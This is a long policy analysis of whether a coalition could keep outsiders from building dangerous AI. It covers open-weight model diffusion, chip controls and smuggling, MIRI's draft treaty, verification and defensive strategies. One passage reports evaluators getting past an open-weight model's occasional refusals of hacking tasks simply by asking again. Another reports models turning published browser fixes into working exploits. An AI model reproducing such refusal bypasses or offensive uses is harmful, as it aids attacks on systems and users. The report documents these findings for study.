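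Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year.

More recently, in February 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model with 35 billion parameters that got about the same capability score from Epoch AI as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of the previous August. Both scores have wide margins of error. The model needs about 18 gigabytes of memory if it is compressed to four bits per parameter, which is common. It then fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, though compression can reduce the quality of its answers.

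The cost of running AI models is falling too. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. A coalition therefore can't expect the cost of computation to deter somebody who already has a dangerous model.

### Help with other restrained technologies

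For an outsider that wants a pathogen or a cyberweapon, C is the cost of whatever it still needs that an available model can't provide. Hacking is the easiest case to measure because it happens entirely on computers.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. In the other, they attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier and then stalled. The simulated network had nobody defending it, so a real attack would be harder.

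Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, they simply asked again. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with $85 for the closed models. In a later test by Epoch AI, the newer GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

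Biology is harder to assess. The finding that AI can help non-experts design dangerous agents covers only the design, and someone still has to make the agent. Working biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialized AI tools, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They use language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding. This shows that the models are useful to people with training and a laboratory, but not how much they would help a novice.

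Written science tests suggest that knowledge spreads to open-weight models especially fast. In CAISI's evaluation, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on a test of expert reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, close to the best closed model's 79 percent. The gap was much wider on a private test of software engineering, which involves long practical tasks, at 44 against 78 percent. The science test was public, which may partly explain why the gap there was smaller.

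None of these results measures uplift, the difference that AI makes to what a person can do. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with AI or with only the internet, then have both groups carry out harmless laboratory procedures that require skills similar to those needed for dangerous ones. A trial that asked only for written plans could overstate the danger, because a good plan doesn't give anyone the manual skill or equipment to carry it out. A trial can also understate the danger, because free models may be better than the ones participants used by the time the results appear.

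### Bottlenecks that remain physical

Someone trying to make a pathogen still needs biological materials, equipment, a place to work and the practical skill to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. AI can explain a failure, but it can't make living cells grow faster. A coalition can monitor some of these inputs, especially materials and equipment that few suppliers sell. It can monitor much less when someone builds a cyberweapon, which may need only a computer and an internet connection.

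Physical bottlenecks limit how much AI could speed up a centrifuge program. Kemp's figures imply that a first bomb takes four years, and developing the centrifuge takes only about half of that time. If AI halved the development time, the total would fall to about three years. Even if AI supplied a perfect design on the first day, the program would still need about two years, along with metal, uranium and a building for the machines.

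## The record of AI chip controls: leakage and substitution

Governments have tried harder to withhold advanced chips than any other physical input to AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain performance limits, and it has expanded the rules several times since. These controls are the closest precedent for a coalition denying AI inputs to an outsider.

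But the chip controls and a coalition for restraint have different aims. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the controls as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier models. The controls put no matching limit on American companies. A lead of a few years is a success for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but not for a coalition that wants to keep outsiders below a fixed level of capability.

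### Where the chokepoints are

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that keep the processor supplied with data. Making the best processors requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer circuits than older machines. The table shows who controls each input in late 2026. The information on China's position comes from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

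| Input | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Cannot buy them, and is unlikely to make its own before 2030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, for almost all of the best AI chips | Its top manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and the smaller XMC are just beginning to produce it in volume |

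Memory is currently the tightest limit on Ascend production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if they made nothing else. But the memory maker CXMT was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, though SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

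The United States did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024, and Chinese companies spent the preceding months stockpiling about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. The ban would therefore take about two years to have its full effect. A coalition that argued in public about a coming ban would also give outsiders time to stockpile.

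### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as diverted from legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of gray-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from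 10 to 80 percent.

The think tank CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and CNAS took this to imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's second method borrows from this work, so the two estimates aren't independent. Customs records are better evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

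Two cases make up about 90 percent of the alleged smuggling, measured in H100-equivalents. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The employees allegedly sold them to a pass-through company, and brokers then sent most of them to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025 alone.

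The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has publicly established where the rest went. Three smaller American cases, involving Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, together cover fewer than 4,000 chips. The Hao Global case ended in a plea deal, but courts have not yet tested many of the other allegations.

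Enforcement has tended to come after the chips have shipped. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024, but Nvidia did not stop selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate because catching a repeat smuggler reveals the earlier deals, but detection doesn't recover the chips already shipped.

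Selling smuggled chips inside China is legal, and the sellers resemble the profit-driven traders who evade ordinary sanctions. The chips can sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls at most roughly double the cost of hardware for a buyer who can find a broker. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, that drop offsets the doubling in less than eight months.

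The gray market can also supply small projects. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, more than enough for a hidden cluster of 100. Closing a legal channel can drive more buyers to the gray market. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and smugglers reportedly moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China by July.

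### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use foreign chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. This was generally legal until November 2026, so the smuggling estimates leave it out. Nobody knows how much Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available for rent. That is a very loose upper limit on Chinese rentals, since customers everywhere else rent from the same pool.

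A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

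The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Besides smugglers, the rule targets countries that tolerate evasion, which may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls of their own.

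It is too early to know whether the rule works, but its threshold allows small projects. A data center needs the license once it provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. That many chips would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a month at 40 percent of their rated speed. Morrison Foerster says the limit covers linked data centers together, but a company could still rent from several unconnected ones. The limit will also allow more capable models each year unless the department lowers it as training becomes more efficient.

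Licensing works only if officials check who the customers are. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer of Nvidia's H200 chip. The buyer's Beijing office appeared vacant, and its owners had links to a fund on the Commerce Department's own trade blacklist.

### How much China makes itself

Chinese manufacturers have taken a large part of their home market. In 2025 they shipped 1.65 million of about 4 million AI accelerator cards, and Huawei made roughly half of the Chinese firms' cards. The usual figure for their share, 41 percent, comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

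| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95%, by Nvidia's account | – | – |
| 2025 | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% | At least 47% |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* and the last from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The 47 percent is the combined share of the five largest Chinese makers.

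These shares count cards, regardless of how much computing each one does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) adds that IDC did not say whether Nvidia's share included its most advanced chips. A large share of the market can also still be a small supply if the market is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, about 25 times as much.

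The quality gap is wide too. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei partly compensates for its slower chips by connecting thousands of them into one system, but its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not complete the run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

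DeepSeek later used Huawei's Ascend chips for part of its V4 model's training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not say which stage of training used them, and the first stage takes far more compute than the later ones. By late 2026, though, at least one Chinese company had trained a competitive model entirely on Chinese chips.

Many Chinese AI chips still depend on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found a processor made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. It expects about a third of 2026's Ascend chips to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest, about half of the total, would use a slower kind of memory that suits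 part of the work of running models.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei hopes to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking processor dies, which fits more transistors into the same area. It has started with phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. The United States leaves many of the tools for joining the layers unrestricted, so stacking may offer a way around the lithography controls. But it is harder with large AI chips, which run much hotter than phone chips and are more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia also plans to stack denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei.

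### Whether the controls hastened substitution

Nvidia's former dominance in China is the main evidence that the controls encouraged substitution. While Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. The controls gave Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had, and those customers find faults that Huawei can then fix. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the policy forced the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. He had a commercial interest in that argument, but the fall in Nvidia's share is consistent with it.

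Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China began trying to make its own chips years before the AI boom. The Chinese government has also turned down American chips. Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. The United States later approved sales of the stronger H200, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and Mills reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Local governments building computing centers in 2025 were often under implicit orders to buy Chinese chips.

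China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to both governments, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Beijing's refusals may be a response to the controls, since a supplier that has cut off a customer once may do it again. The pause in American enrichment orders in the 1970s had a similar effect on reactor fuel customers.

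Controls on finished chips and controls on the equipment and parts used to make them probably work against each other. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for substitutes such as Huawei's, while restrictions on lithography machines and memory limit how many Huawei can make. A coalition that had to choose would do better to restrict the machines and memory, because outsiders would take much longer to replace them than finished chips.

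### How long it has lasted and what delay it bought

The chip controls are four years old and still restrict China's supply. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, they will continue to do so until at least 2030, about eight years after they began. Predictions beyond 2030 are speculative. One participant in an online discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030, partly because it might have EUV machines by then. Even an optimistic forecast gives no reason to think this chokepoint could last for decades.

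Chip controls are still valuable while they last. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

The delay in AI capability has been much shorter. In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that Chinese frontier models were six to nine months behind American ones. Smuggling, rented computers, stockpiled parts and better algorithms have helped Chinese developers keep up despite weaker hardware. The controls may not have caused the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have had less computing power even without the controls.

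The controls have preserved an American advantage, but China still has enough compute to build powerful models. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site, but according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), that amounts to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Barnett gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training a frontier model. With Chinese memory, Huawei might manage only 1 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028, but that would still fill about twelve such sites a year.

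### If China were a member

If China joined the coalition, members could use the same chokepoints against much weaker outsiders. China is the largest known destination for smuggled chips, and its government could outlaw the resale trade that it now permits. The coalition would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which are home to the main suppliers of lithography, fabrication and memory. An outsider would then have to replace all three inputs without Chinese help. China itself has not managed to replace them, despite its large industry and heavy state support.

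The coalition would also have to guard China's chip industry. Huawei and its suppliers would have to refuse to sell to outsiders, as Nvidia and ASML would, and each additional manufacturer is another possible source of leaks. Brokers could start smuggling chips out of China instead of into it. About 18 percent of the compute added since 2022 is already outside the two countries, and a ban on new exports would not remove it.

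A member that decided to leave would be the harder problem. China could leave with its own factories, engineers and data centers, and after 2030 a cutoff might harm it much less than it would now. The United States could leave too, and would lose access to ASML's machines and TSMC's factories only if the Dutch and Taiwanese governments were willing to cut it off. Chokepoints could help these two powers restrain everyone else for a time, but they would need another way to restrain each other.

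## Treaty designs and how they treat outsiders

Several authors have drafted agreements meant to restrain the great powers as well as everyone else. No government has adopted one, but the drafts show where people who have worked through the details expect enforcement to fail.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join later. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

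Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already used about three times that much to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also bans further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

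The limit on clusters makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, but two years to perform 10^24. Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table shows the researchers' judgments about finding clusters and the time each cluster would need to perform 10^24 FLOP at the same speed per chip.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
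|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years |

Inside member states, the authorities could search for chips using sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians. In an outsider's territory, the coalition would have to rely mostly on intelligence, and it might not find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips before the cluster finished a forbidden training run, which could take less than two weeks. The draft allows for this by setting the limit below the level it treats as dangerous. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the same cluster would need more than three years.

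That margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as is commonly assumed, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after about four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model across many small clusters. According to the draft, members could watch the people involved, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical. Barnett's finding that a few people with eight chips can do useful research makes such monitoring look harder. In April 2026, MIRI was still studying how to detect training across scattered clusters.

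### What outsiders would face

Members would by default refuse to sell an outsider AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorization to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, a rule that covers far more than AI chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored computers in member states, though the draft suggests that members could end this too. MIRI would add import bans on outsiders' AI services, so that firms ignoring the limits couldn't undercut firms that observe them. Researchers who moved to an outsider's territory to do forbidden work would risk arrest. States that joined would share in the benefits of supervised AI.

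Under the draft treaty, any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence. The member would first use sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. It could then sabotage the project, seize its chips or disable its hardware by military force. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government.

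Under the draft's definitions, unauthorized training beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the coalition wouldn't have to prove what an outsider intended. But a state that trained a model no more advanced than DeepSeek's 2025 model could become a target. Its main protection would be the requirement that any action against it be necessary and proportionate.

The treaty leaves much of the enforcement to whichever members are willing. Members must assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not impede them, but they need not help detect violations abroad. Any member may take Protective Actions without prior approval, and the others promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, funds the regular budget. These rules suit a danger so serious that one capable state would act alone, but they work less well for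 a small or doubtful violation, where every member may wait for another to act.

Inspections are easier to block, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires the consent of every council member. Either great power could therefore prevent one on its own territory or a client state's. Russia's veto of the panel on North Korea shows how a patron can use such a power. The draft limits the damage by giving both governments everything the coalition's technical body learns, and both would also run their own intelligence efforts. But one government could still end up attacking a site that the other had closed to inspectors.

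### How outsiders could undo it

An outsider could defeat the agreement by building superintelligence itself, but MIRI lists several less direct ways too:

- Members could secretly move forbidden research to an outsider's territory.
- A few leading researchers could emigrate and greatly strengthen a weak program.
- An outsider could develop a model more capable than any available in member states, which would make merely running AI more dangerous.
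- Outsiders could improve chips and algorithms until dangerous training needed only a small cluster.
- A state could rush to finish before anyone stopped it, which might draw members into the race.

The rest of the list concerns the costs of monitoring outsiders and competing with their firms, which would discourage states from joining.

MIRI's proposal relies mainly on outsiders running short of chips. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock should shrink if the embargo holds. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of algorithms research to overcome the coalition's advantage. Barnett found that such research needs little compute, so this expectation may be optimistic.

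Without global enforcement, a pause would delay AI development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about others, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They also concede that the full agreement may not last as long as it is needed. Two of the threats they name are countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by member states, and they find it hard to predict how well enforcement would contain either. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

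Historical precedents give little reason to expect such a coalition to last. MIRI likens it to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Soviet Union and the Western Allies, and accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The longest of its seven examples, the front that China's Nationalists and Communists formed against Japan, lasted ten years. Those allies also had a visible enemy, while members of an AI coalition would have to keep fearing a danger that their own success had prevented.

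A great power that left would become the most dangerous outsider of all. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they mention stronger options:

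- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.
- New chips could require regular permission from several states to keep working.
- Members could place key data centers in third countries, which could seize them.

These measures would bind the two powers more tightly than a promise to disarm if they leave the treaty. They would also let each power cripple the other's AI industry, which may be why the draft omits them.

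### Limits set by breakout time

A fixed compute limit doesn't guarantee the coalition enough time to respond to a violation. A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, instead starts from the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to build what the agreement prohibits. It is modeled on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

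The reasoning depends on AI speeding up its own development. A better AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state produce the other half. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A model at the 80 percent mark may be harmless in itself and still leave the coalition too little time to respond.

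The proposal would keep everyone at least two to three years away from AI that fully automates its own improvement and from AI that enables attacks with biological weapons. Nobody can estimate this time precisely, so the target is meant to give slow-moving institutions at least one year to react even if the estimate is badly wrong.

The coalition would keep adjusting the limit. It could change how capable a model may be, how many chips anyone may hold, or both, since a weaker model with twice as many chips might leave about the same breakout time. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the coalition could order its members to delete their newest models and return to the previous generation. If somebody released a model above the capability limit, the coalition would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

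That last rule penalizes members for an outsider's violation. A hostile state could damage members' industries just by publishing a model, and every cut would give members another reason to leave. MIRI's draft has a milder version of this problem. The head of its technical body can tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency, after which both great powers must approve the change.

### When open-weight models are near the limit

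Members can delete their own best models, but they can't recall one that somebody has published, so the coalition can't push a developer's starting point below the best open-weight model. The September proposal put open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones and forecast fully automated self-improvement within one to two years. On those figures, deleting the closed models would raise the breakout time to about 18 to 32 months for a developer with today's resources. With the three-month lag that Raschka reported in December, the range would be 15 to 27 months.

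Deleting models might therefore fall short of even the two-year minimum. The coalition would have to gain the remaining time by limiting chips, which works only against outsiders that don't already have enough of them. A published model may already be close to or past the dangerous level of help with biological weapons. Lowering the limit for everyone else would not restore the lost time.

Many existing models already exceed MIRI's limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the open-weight models, so they set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training to prevent large modifications. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s reach that limit in about ten weeks. A group with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could start with a published model and break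 the rule in a few months, provided the model fits in the cluster's memory.

If a published model is dangerous to run, the coalition would also have to control how people use it. Scher and colleagues expect this to require much more invasive measures.

A coalition could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to monitor the chips instead, because destroying them would also end most uses the agreement permits.

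### What inspectors can check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check what large numbers of AI chips are doing. It draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and identifies six largely independent layers of verification. The study does not assess outsiders separately, so the last column of the table is an inference.

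| Layer | How it works | Use against an outsider that refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Little, since the outsider controls the chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | None |
| Sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other measurements with declared work | None |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Some, if members offer them asylum |
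| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Little, except with people who have left |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | The main source of evidence |

Each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, so combining them provides backups. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 98 percent, but whistleblowers and intelligence alone would catch 75 percent. The coalition would therefore have less information about the states it had most reason to watch. The first three layers also need more research before they can withstand a determined cheat.

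Baker and colleagues' methods cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they may miss much smaller projects, including many that MIRI's draft would forbid.

To help attribute violations, the study also suggests requiring cloud companies and host governments to report any they could reasonably be expected to notice, and treating a failure to report as a sign of complicity. This would narrow the list of suspects, as would holding host states accountable. But an outsider has accepted no duty to report, so its silence would be weaker evidence of complicity.

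Baker and colleagues judge that indefinitely preventing violations of a fixed limit on compute or capability is probably unviable. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, the researchers would use verification mainly to learn about new capabilities early and prepare defenses before they spread. Limits on chip manufacturing and large research experiments could provide more time, but the researchers consider this costly.

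MIRI's draft already contains such limits. MIRI disagrees with Baker and colleagues more about whether a coalition could stop current trends than about where those trends lead. Members could slow chip production and research at home, but they would also have to stop both in countries that never joined.

### Defenses instead of permanent denial

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads. Toner compares the falling cost of a given capability to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors in that world could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

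Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to secure power grids against hacking, screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new models and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner supports limited efforts of this kind but opposes trying to deny access forever, which would become more invasive and less effective every year.

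The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. The history of centrifuges suggests that even the need for enriched uranium was a weaker barrier than it looked.

Adaptation could also be too slow. Screening rules might take effect in the months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, but securing a country's infrastructure or developing vaccines against whole families of viruses would probably take longer. Toner acknowledges that this buffer may be too short and that the strategy could fail if several dangers arrived at once.

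Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favor attack so strongly that no feasible defense would suffice. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might have the advantage for a while. For instance, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to attack them before defenders finish. Superintelligence might also create entirely new kinds of weapons. In a reply to Toner, MIRI agrees that restricting access is very difficult while the best models keep improving, but denies that they have to keep improving.

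Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI and excludes AI systems that escape human control. Toner sees promise in using chip controls to limit how many actors can build the largest clusters. A coalition could therefore restrict large training runs while its members prepared for the misuse of smaller models. Good defenses would also reduce what an attacker stands to gain, and they would help even if the coalition never identified the attacker.

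### Coalitions that start without the great powers

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China wanting restraint. Another proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition and press the great powers to accept verified limits such as MIRI's. Middle powers are states that can't compete in the race to superintelligence but would suffer if it went badly. The United States and China would be the most important outsiders to this coalition.

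Coalition members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from outside the coalition. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense. The agreement would set the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would impose it together. This would make it harder for members to leave enforcement to others, and it would spread any retaliation across the coalition.

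The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. According to the proposal, membership should become more attractive as the coalition grows. One great power might even join to pressure the other.

Hagen and Schneider's simulations suggest that 20 percent is too low, since a coalition facing retaliation needed well over half of the world's GDP for tariffs to help. A coalition with a small economy could make up for it by controlling essential inputs. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips, and neither American nor Chinese chipmakers could quickly replace both. But the entry condition counts only GDP and population, so the coalition could begin without either country. It would be safer to require that members include states that control an essential input.

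Military threats from middle powers would have little effect on two nuclear-armed states, so the coalition would have to rely almost entirely on trade for leverage. The proposal warns that trade may not be enough, because great powers that believe superintelligence is within reach may accept even complete economic isolation for a while in return for a chance at total victory. The coalition would therefore have to gain influence before they reach that point.

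### A club of democracies or universal membership

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate AI regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the proposal treats universal participation as a distant aspiration. An AI-designed pathogen or the effects of losing control of a powerful system would cross the coalition's borders.

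Ryan argues that a closed club could not easily see what was happening outside its membership, and that excluded states would have had no part in writing the rules they were expected to follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, by contrast, covered rivals as well as friends. Ryan acknowledges that inspections can be hard to negotiate, since talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work. Ryan still concludes that governments should begin designing inspections for AI early.

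A club of democracies would control most of today's chokepoints in chipmaking. It could agree on penalties more easily than a body that included the states most likely to face them. But it would leave out China, which already has enough compute to build powerful models. That is a serious problem for a coalition that needs every capable developer to stop, and being left out would also give China a reason to supply other outsiders.

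Universal membership also has problems. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 includes rivals, and it can hardly judge whether any individual state complies. Ryan would give a broadly legitimate body authority to restrict the most dangerous systems, but doesn't explain how that body would deal with a state that refused to join or obey.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan between a closed club and a universal body. The plan calls for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such a coalition could be easier to sustain than an indefinite ban because its members would keep advancing, so they could stay ahead of outsiders, and they would need to enforce the limits only until the transition was over.

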